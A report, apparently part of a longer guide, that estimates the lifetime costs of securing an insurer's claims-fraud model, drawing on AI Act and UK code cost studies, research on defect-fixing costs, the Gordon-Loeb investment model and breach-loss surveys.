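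The insurer should also close the old query interface, cancel its keys and set its servers to reject the retired version. It should then send a test claim to check that it gets no response. The hosting company should confirm in writing when its backups will expire. These steps matter even for an obsolete model, because its successor may share much of its data and many of its weaknesses.

Evidence from an incident needs an exception. If a court case or a disputed claim depends on the old weights, the insurer could keep one encrypted copy offline, require two people to open it, and set a date to review whether it still needs the copy.

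## What does security-by-design cost over a system's life?

Security-by-design costs money in every phase of a system's life, and most of the costs recur. The insurer pays once for its first threat assessment, but pays for log reviews, tests and updates for as long as the model runs.

| Cost | Main phases | One-off or recurring | For the insurer (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Design, operation, retirement | Both | A threat assessment before launch, monthly log reviews, deletion of old copies |
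| Tools and outside services | Development, operation | Mostly recurring | File scanners, a yearly penetration test |
| Extra computing | Development, operation | Recurs with each retraining and each query | Encrypted memory on the servers |
| Lost accuracy or features | Operation | Recurring | Explanations only for refused claims |
| Slower releases | Deployment | Recurs with each update | Three days of security tests before each monthly version |
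| Compliance | Design, operation | Both | Setting up a quality system, then maintaining it |

The cost of slower releases is hard to estimate because it depends on how quickly fraudsters change their methods. Three days of tests a month would keep the previous model in service for 36 extra days a year.

Recurring costs also depend on how an owner reads the guidance. Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" in the UK code as anything from continuous checks for high-risk systems to annual checks for low-risk ones. An owner who tests quarterly pays roughly four times as much for testing as one who tests annually, and both can claim to follow the code.

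### The price of a hardened model

Adversarial training adds manipulated inputs to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. The best-known version, from Madry and colleagues (2018), searches in several steps for a damaging alteration to each training example. Each step takes about as much computing as ordinary training on that example.

Shafahi and colleagues (2019) measured how adversarial training affects training time and accuracy on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and produced a model that was 95.0% accurate on normal images but failed on practically all manipulated ones. Adversarial training took 5,418 minutes, nearly seven times as long. It raised accuracy on manipulated images to about 46% and lowered accuracy on normal images to 87.3%. A faster variant took only 785 minutes and gave similar protection,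 but accuracy on normal images still fell, to 86.0%.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model and adds random noise during training, which makes it harder to tell whether a particular person's record was included. A number called epsilon measures the guarantee, and a lower value means stronger privacy. With epsilon at 8 in Abadi and colleagues (2016), accuracy fell by about 1.3 percentage points on handwritten digits and from 80% to 73% on CIFAR-10. De and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with the same epsilon and no outside data, but training without differential privacy reaches about 95%.

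These losses don't transfer to insurance claims, but even a much smaller one would be expensive. If the insurer's model became one percentage point less accurate, it would return 30,000 more wrong results a month. If partners had to check each of those claims by hand at $20 a claim, the checks would cost $600,000 a month (illustration). The partners would pay most of that, so it might never appear in the insurer's security budget.

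The insurer should therefore train a trial version and measure the loss on its own claims before committing to either method. The case for adversarial training is weak here, because the fraudsters the insurer worries about edit claims by hand. Differential privacy would be easier to justify if the insurer had trained the model on medical records.

### Logs are cheap to keep and expensive to read

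If each query adds 5 kilobytes to the logs, the insurer collects 15 gigabytes a month, or 180 gigabytes a year. Amazon's list price for standard storage has long been about 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping a full year of logs would cost about $50 a year. Software that makes the logs searchable costs more, but at this volume it is still a small expense.

Staff time is the real expense. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of an information security analyst at $124,910 in May 2024, and benefits make up about 30% of what a private employer spends on staff. One analyst therefore costs roughly $178,000 a year, or $86 an hour. If it takes four hours to investigate each partner that a copying detector flags, the detector's false alarm rate largely determines the bill (illustration, with two real copiers among 2,000 partners):

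| False alarm rate | Partners flagged each month | Hours a month | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 8 | 32 | $33,000 |
| 1% | 22 | 88 | $90,000 |
| 7.3% | 148 | 592 | $608,000 |

Computing for a misuse classifier on a language model that summarised claims would also cost little, but reviewing 1,500 flags a month would take about $128,000 of staff time a year. An owner who compares detectors by licence fee or computing cost leaves out the larger expense, which is staff time for reviewing flags.

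### The UK code has no price

In 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked organisations what it would cost them to follow its proposed AI security code. Its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 62% of the 65 that answered expected financial implications, but very few supplied the supporting data DSIT had asked for. Respondents wrote instead about limited capacity, and some expected trouble finding people with the right skills.

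The government replied that it believed a successful attack would cost more than good security, but gave no figure of its own. That answer is reasonable for many firms but doesn't help any particular firm decide how much to spend. According to DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, organisations that follow the AI code should also follow, at a minimum, the government's codes for software and cyber governance. A firm that starts with none of them will therefore have to pay for more than the AI code alone.

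### How the EU priced the AI Act

The European Commission did produce numbers, with the help of the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) took as its standard unit an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. A system that cost twice as much counted as two units. For each legal requirement, the researchers listed the tasks involved, took the minutes for each task from a German government table, and multiplied the total by an average wage of €32 an hour. They then added any software or permanent staff:

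| Requirement | Hours of work | Staff and software added | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | None | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | One-twentieth of a data officer, €3,200 a year | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | None | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | One-tenth of a data scientist, €6,400 a year; €500 of software | €7,764 |

The fifth requirement, robustness and accuracy, is the closest to security. Its tasks include listing outside threats and testing the model against adversarial examples, which may lead to retraining. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the total cost of all five requirements at 17% of development cost, or about €28,900 per unit. Subtracting the cost of the other four leaves roughly €10,400 for robustness and accuracy.

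The method probably understates recurring work. The figure for user information includes 30 hours for answering queries, which the table labels as a monthly amount but counts only once. Answering them for a year would cost €11,520 per unit. Businesses also told the researchers that €32 an hour was too low, but the researchers kept it as an EU average because the complaints came from firms in richer countries.

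### Why the critics' figure was ten times higher

The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, published a far larger estimate in 2021. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also puts the cost of one high-risk product at up to €400,000 for a small business, about 40% of the profits of a firm with €10 million in turnover.

CEPS replied that Mueller had probably applied the 17% to all spending on AI. The Act's main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of the total, so the €31 billion would fall to €3.1 billion. CEPS then lowered the estimate further because many companies already do some of what the Act requires.

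The €400,000 comes instead from the cost of a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for how a company designs, tests and corrects its products. Providers of high-risk systems need one. CEPS estimated that it would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up from nothing, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The upper figure plus one year of maintenance is €401,400. Mueller included this cost. Commission staff said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that including it would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures.

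The two sides also disagreed about accuracy and robustness. The Commission argued that companies must provide these anyway to sell their products. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if this were true, it would undermine the need for the law. A spokesperson answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will.

CEPS has the better argument on the total, since it is wrong to apply the cost of high-risk rules to all AI spending. Mueller's figure for a single company is more defensible, provided the company starts with nothing in place. Both estimates predate the final Act, and neither measured what any company had actually spent.

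Later figures from industry are also high. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put annual operating costs at €300,000, certification at more than €200,000 and personnel at €100,000. The association represents companies that would have to pay these costs. The delay to the high-risk rules gives those companies time but, as the trade association ACT points out, doesn't make compliance cheaper. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) puts expected administrative savings at up to €5 billion by 2029, but that estimate covers a whole package of digital measures.

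### Two per cent of sales or 17% of development

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) estimates that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of software and devices, would cost up to about €29 billion across a market with a turnover of up to €1,485 billion. The total covers new security requirements, conformity assessment, documentation and reporting.

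That is about 2% of turnover, which can't be compared directly with the AI Act's 17% because the 17% is a share of development cost. A successful product earns far more than it cost to develop. If its sales were ten times its development cost, the AI Act's 17% would come to 1.7% of sales. The Cyber Resilience Act figure is also an average over products as different as door locks and operating systems, so it is a poor guide to one custom model.

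### What companies spend and what services cost

Company-wide surveys provide another comparison. IANS Research and Artico Search, an advisory firm and a recruitment firm, reported in 2025 that security took 10.9% of their respondents' IT budgets, down from 11.9% a year earlier. Security budgets grew by 4%, half the previous year's rate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found a similar share, 9%, in its 2024 survey. In a 2025 survey by ISC2, a professional association that sells security certifications, a third of respondents said their organisations lacked the resources to staff their teams adequately.

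A fixed share of the IT budget is a bad way to set security spending for a single system. If the insurer spent $1 million a year running its model, 10% would be $100,000, which would pay for little more than half an analyst. Large companies can manage on 10% overall because thousands of employees and systems share the same firewalls, login system and security team, but a custom model also needs some security work that no other system shares.

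Prices for outside help vary enormously. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) asked providers what one customer pays in a year for each of their most popular services:

| Estimated price per customer per year | 236 AI security services | 875 software security services |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | Included in the row below, if any |
| Under £5,000 | Not given separately | 39% |
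| £50,000 or more | 37% | 7% |

These are sellers' estimates, and many of the sellers said there was no average customer. Some AI security services are still at the proof-of-concept stage, which may partly explain why so many are free. DSIT concludes that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That is convincing for ordinary software security but less so for AI security, where more than a third of the services cost at least £50,000 a year.

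### A five-year budget for the insurer

The illustrative budget below takes its unit costs for staff, outside services and the quality system from the sources above, but the quantities are assumptions. It converts euros at $1.18, the rate in the Commission's study, and pounds at $1.30, and assumes constant prices for five years.

| Item | Low case | High case | Low, five years | High, five years |
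|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and set-up | 3 months of an analyst's time | 12 months | $45,000 | $178,000 |
| Security staff | 1 analyst | 2 analysts | $890,000 | $1,780,000 |
| Random checks of low-risk claims, at $200 each | 50 a month | 300 a month | $600,000 | $3,600,000 |
| Outside services | 3 software services at £5,000 a year | The same, plus 2 AI services at £50,000 | $98,000 | $748,000 |
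| Extra computing and storage | 4% of a $50,000 yearly bill | 20% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Quality management system | Not required | New system at €330,000, plus maintenance | None | $811,000 |
| Retirement | 2 weeks of an analyst's time | 2 months | $7,000 | $30,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$1.65 million** | **$7.2 million** |

Over five years, security would cost the insurer between 83% and 360% of what the model cost to build. That is between 0.9 and 4 cents per query over 180 million queries. Neither case includes adversarial training or differential privacy. Spending could exceed the high case, because £50,000 is the bottom of the survey's top price band.

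The number of claims that investigators check at random has the largest effect on the total cost, accounting for $3 million of the $5.5 million difference between the two cases. The cheaper option also finds far fewer false claims. With 50 checks a month, a rise in false claims from 1% to 3% of the low-risk group would raise the expected number found each month from 0.5 to 1.5, which staff could easily mistake for chance.

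Whether these checks belong in a security budget is debatable. The insurer also needs them to measure the model's accuracy and collect new training data, so it might pay for them even if nobody attacked the model. Excluding the checks lowers the totals to $1.05 million and $3.6 million and makes staff the largest item. CEPS and its critics disagreed on the same point. An insurer that wants to know what security adds to its costs should leave out work it would do anyway, but its finance department still has to pay for that work.

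Other assumptions matter too:

- At the Commission's €32 an hour, one analyst would cost about $79,000 a year instead of $178,000, and the low total would fall by about $500,000.
- If the copying detector wrongly flagged 7.3% of honest partners instead of 1%, the extra investigations would add about $2.6 million over five years.
- If a new security measure lowered the model's accuracy by one percentage point, the hand checks would cost partners $7.2 million in a single year, as much as the whole high case.

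The quality management system appears only in the high case because the insurer's model is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. If the model were classified as high-risk, the insurer would probably not need to pay the full $811,000, since a regulated insurer already has many of the necessary procedures. It might also have to meet the Act's other requirements, which would cost up to $340,000 (17% of a $2 million model). Part of that sum would cover tests and records that the staff in the budget already produce.

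### What a small firm can buy or share

Small firms pay more in proportion to their size because many of these costs are not much lower for them than for large firms. For a firm with an annual turnover of €10 million, setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost 1.9% to 3.3% of that turnover. In its assessment of the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission accepted that the burden would in principle be heavier for smaller manufacturers than for large ones, which can spread the cost over more products.

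The European Commission's AI Act cost study assumes that a data officer can work on several products, so it charges each unit for only one-twentieth of an officer. At that rate, a whole officer costs €64,000 a year. A company with only one model can't spread that cost across products, so it must add the work to an existing employee's job or hire a consultant for a few days a month.

Suppose a firm with 20 employees builds a model for $200,000, buys three software security services at £5,000 each, and pays an outside company for a quarter of an analyst's time. The security would cost about $64,000 a year, or $320,000 over five years, which is 160% of the model's cost. The insurer's low case, without the random claim checks, comes to 53%.

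The firm should spend first on ordinary security. CISA argues that problems specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure, because an attacker who can exploit an unpatched server does not need to fool the model. The firm should therefore buy a standard penetration test before paying specialists to test attacks on the model. Cloud hosting can provide encryption, backups and access controls more cheaply than a small team could build them, though the firm still has to configure them correctly and watch for breaches at the host.

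ETSI's standards are free, as is the UK government's implementation guide, which was published partly for small companies. According to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), the AI Act now lets small companies use simplified technical documentation and a quality system scaled to their size. It also gives them priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a product under a regulator's supervision. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover now qualify as well. ACT cautions that the entry rules for the EU-level sandbox are not yet settled, and that too few organisations can carry out the assessments some high-risk systems need.

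A small firm may be unable to buy every security service it needs. In DSIT's survey, 27% of AI security providers offered no help with disposing of data and models properly, and 16% offered none with regular security updates. Smaller providers typically sold only one or two AI services, most often penetration testing. The firm should keep its own list of where its model files are, since it may have to delete them without outside help.

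## Does spending on security early save money later?

The 2023 guidelines say that security-by-design takes significant resources throughout a system's life, but argue that it prevents costly redesigns later. CISA makes a similar argument, calling AI the "high interest credit card" of technical debt, the future work that builds up when engineers take shortcuts. Neither gives figures.

The case for spending early depends on how much more a late fix costs. If a late fix costs 100 times as much as an early one, fixing early is cheaper on average whenever the chance of needing the fix is above 1%, but if it costs only three times as much, the chance has to be above 33%. These figures leave out any harm an attacker does before the late fix.

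### Where the factor of 100 comes from

According to the software newsletter Computer Things, a web search for the cost of a bug brings up many articles claiming that bugs cost 100 times as much to fix late as early, with a chart from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Security companies cite the institute too. Synopsys' *cost to fix bugs during each sdlc phase* credits it with finding that a bug costs six times as much to fix during implementation as during design.

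Laurent Bossavit searched for the study and could not find it. *Rubric*, an account of the search, explains that the institute was a corporate training programme that did no research and changed its name before 1982. Any project data behind the figure would therefore be more than 40 years old.

A better source is Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which used data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. It showed costs rising about a hundredfold on large projects and much less on small ones. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation back to this book or related works. They couldn't check its data because the original studies had not published it.

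They also examined a table of nine "studies" in a 2004 report on NASA projects. Only one used real project data. Four were invented examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. *Diseased disciplines* describes a similar problem with another chart, whose author had admitted in an earlier article that the study did not record repair times accurately, and had used averages from other studies instead.

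Some large projects may well have had such costs. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that defects cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, to fix after delivery as early on, but they did not supply the data. By contrast, NASA's Johnson Space Center reported that some non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in one.

### What 171 projects showed

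Menzies and colleagues then measured the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web portals and medical devices. Developers logged their working time, and the researchers divided the time for each review or test by the number of defects it removed. The median times were:

| Where the error began | Fixed early | Fixed late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in unit testing | 3.0 |
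| Requirements | 13 minutes, in requirements review | 33 minutes, in integration testing | 2.5 |
| Design | 11 minutes, in design review | 14 minutes, in acceptance testing | 1.3 |
| Code | 10 minutes, in code review | 16 minutes, in acceptance testing | 1.6 |

Only the increase for planning errors was statistically significant. Repair times varied too much to rule out a doubling or tripling for other errors, but the study found no increase close to a factor of 100.

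The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six people and a median duration of 61 days. They all used the Team Software Process, a method that emphasises removing defects early, and two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed it. The data also stop before delivery, whereas the guidelines also cover systems in use. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases even before delivery, and that increases that large would have shown up in their data.

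A later analysis of about 7,000 defects, *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, also rejects claims that fixing costs rise by orders of magnitude. It adds that finding mistakes early has its own cost. People may be unwilling to read a requirements document but willing to try out working software, and some coding mistakes appear only when the parts run together.

### Is machine learning different?

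There seems to be no comparable study of machine learning. CISA's "credit card" phrase comes from a 2014 paper by Google engineers, who described the problem from experience and did not measure repair costs.

The cost of a late fix probably depends on what needs fixing. The insurer could add a query limit at any time for about the same cost as at launch. It retrains its model every month, so a small correction to the training data could wait for the next run at little extra cost. Removing detailed scores would be harder once 2,000 partners had built software that relied on them.

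Missing records can be the most expensive gap to fix later. Suppose, for illustration, that the insurer learns one source corrupted a tenth of its investigators' 5,000 verdicts, which cost $200 each. If it recorded where each verdict came from, it can recheck only the 500 suspect ones for $100,000. Otherwise it has to recheck all 5,000 for $1 million. At a 2% yearly chance of such an attack, the records would save $18,000 a year on average. This supports early spending on records, but not on every security measure.

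### How much is worth spending?

The damage from an attack may far exceed the cost of repair. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to prevent such losses. They calculate the expected loss by multiplying the loss from a breach by the chance of an attack and by v, the chance that the attack succeeds without extra security. Spending z on security lowers the chance of success, and the firm should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

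The answer depends on how quickly spending lowers the chance of success. Gordon and Loeb examined two broad classes of formula for the chance that remains:

v / (αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how effective the spending is, with α above 0 and β at least 1. In both classes, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

For the insurer, a 10% yearly chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $200,000. If spending z divides this by 1 + 0.00002z, the first formula applies with β = 1, and the costs are (illustration):

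| Yearly spending | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $25,000 | $133,000 | $158,000 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| $100,000 | $67,000 | $167,000 |
| $200,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 |

The best choice is to spend $50,000, which is below the ceiling of about $74,000. Even the low estimate of the insurer's security budget, about $210,000 a year without the random claim checks, exceeds the total expected loss. The insurer could justify that budget only if the spending also prevented other losses, such as fraud.

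In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples using the second formula, a firm should spend nothing extra on security if an attack has less than about a 10% chance of success or more than about a 70% chance. Above 70%, protection costs too much for what it achieves. Slow copying by a partner with a valid account may be one such threat.

### When the 37% ceiling fails

Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives other formulas that satisfy Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but call for spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition raises this to nearly 100%. Gordon and Loeb also assume that a firm can buy security in small amounts, but many controls are all-or-nothing. If a $150,000 control prevented the insurer's $200,000 expected loss entirely, buying it would save $50,000 a year, even though it costs 75% of the expected loss.

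The model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who responds to the defender, and finds that Gordon and Loeb's model often recommends too little spending. Attacks can also come in clusters, as Fireworks AI found in October 2026. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to cover them. The 37% figure is therefore a useful check on an ambitious budget, but it isn't a limit.

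### What a wrong guess costs

The insurer doesn't know that the chance of a loss is 10%. If it spends $50,000 on that assumption, a wrong guess would have these consequences (illustration):

| True yearly chance | Best spending | Extra expected cost of spending $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Nothing | $25,000 |
| 5% | $21,000 | $9,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | None |
| 20% | $91,000 | $17,000 |
| 40% | $150,000 | $100,000 |

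Misjudging the chance of an attack by a factor of two costs fairly little, but underestimating it by a factor of four is costly. The 2022 practitioner survey reported rates of about 2% to 14% for attacks that respondents had ever encountered. Even if these were yearly rates, they would justify spending anywhere from nothing to about $68,000.

The effectiveness of spending, α, is just as uncertain. The insurer should spend about $41,000 if α were half as large, and nothing if it were a quarter as large. Nobody has measured α for the insurer's controls, so the $50,000 figure looks exact but depends on two guesses.

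### Early design can limit the damage

Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, so it shows how much to spend but not when. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) distinguishes monitoring and incident response, which make a breach less likely, from access limits and separated data, which reduce the damage if one happens. This distinction helps with timing because owners generally decide on access limits and data separation when they design the system.

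Suppose a design change halved the insurer's possible loss to $1 million. The best yearly spending on other security would fall to $21,000, and the total expected yearly cost would fall from $150,000 to about $91,000, saving roughly $293,000 over five years. Waiting two years to make the change would reduce that saving to $176,000, even if the change cost no more to make later (illustration).

Choi's model also suggests that if more capable AI needs broader access to a firm's systems, and a breach would be very expensive, the firm may do best to use better AI less widely. Controls that limit the damage would then let the firm use the system more, a benefit that a calculation of losses leaves out. This result is theoretical, and it does not hold if the firm can adopt better AI without granting broader access.

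### Estimates of breach losses

The Ponemon Institute conducts the annual study behind the most widely quoted loss figures, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a global average of $4.99 million per breach, and $6 million for model inversion, in which attackers reconstruct training data. The study covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reports that Ponemon interviewed more than 3,550 security staff and executives.

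More than 20% of the organisations in the study reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application. In the study's 2025 edition, 13% of 600 organisations had suffered an AI-related breach, according to American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*. These percentages don't measure the yearly chance of an attack because the study selects organisations that have had a breach.

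The most common causes listed in IBM (2026) were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). These are ordinary security problems, which supports CISA's advice to secure the surrounding software first.

IBM also found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. This is weak evidence for such controls without the equivalent share among organisations that had no breach. If 92% of those also lacked controls, the figures would show no connection between controls and breaches.

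Breaches contained within 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, compared with $5.65 million for slower ones, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). This may be partly because serious breaches take longer to contain. Organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security had costs $1.93 million lower than those that used none, but they may also have had larger security teams or better software. IBM sells security products, which is another reason to treat this saving with caution.

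None of these averages measures the cost of a copied fraud model. If the insurer used $4.99 million instead of its own $2 million estimate, the best level of spending in the earlier calculation would rise from $50,000 to $108,000. The insurer would then base its budget on other companies' customer records, lost sales and legal bills.

### When other people bear the loss

The calculations so far count only the insurer's own losses. Suppose a breach would also cost partners and claimants $3 million. The total expected loss would then be $500,000 a year, and the best amount to spend on security would be $108,000. An insurer that considered only its own loss would still spend $50,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts weaker incentives when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It also notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a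 less cautious competitor.

A supplier may spend too little on security even when its customers benefit from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells several competing firms access to a language model. The company may underinvest in safety because its fees don't capture the full benefit to those firms. The insurer is in a similar position with its 2,000 partners, although Tsoy studies everyday errors, such as unqualified advice, and not theft.

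Security can also shift attacks to other targets. If fraudsters respond to the insurer's new checks by targeting another insurer, the checks save less for society than for the firm that paid for them. Firms may then overspend on keeping attackers away.

### What liability, insurance and regulation would change

The same formula shows how different rules could change the insurer's decision (illustration):

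| Who pays for a breach | Insurer's share of the loss | Best yearly spending for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer pays only its own costs | $2 million | $50,000 |
| It must compensate everyone in full | $5 million | $108,000 |
| Victims can prove their case one time in four | $2.75 million on average | $67,000 |
| It need not compensate others, and a fixed-price policy covers all but $200,000 | $200,000 | Nothing |

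Liability works poorly if victims can't trace the harm. A claimant whose medical details appear online may have no way to tell whether they came from the insurer, a partner or a hospital.

Insurance can weaken or restore the incentive to spend on security, depending on how the premium is set. If the premium falls by as much as better security reduces the expected payout, the insured company again has a reason to spend. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that mandatory insurance and strict liability, which applies even without negligence, both make companies bear rare but large losses. But a company can't price security accurately if it doesn't know how often attacks happen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI-related harms seen so far. Some owners may therefore already have cover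 at a price that doesn't reflect how well they protect their models.

A regulator could instead set a minimum standard. In Tsoy's model, this raises investment in safety, but a strict standard cuts profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. A standard that suited the insurer could also be too expensive for a firm with a $200,000 model and few outside users.

Mandatory incident reporting would help owners and their insurers replace guesses like the 10% with measured rates. The EU's existing reporting duties would provide little information about how often models are copied, because copying may not trigger any of them.
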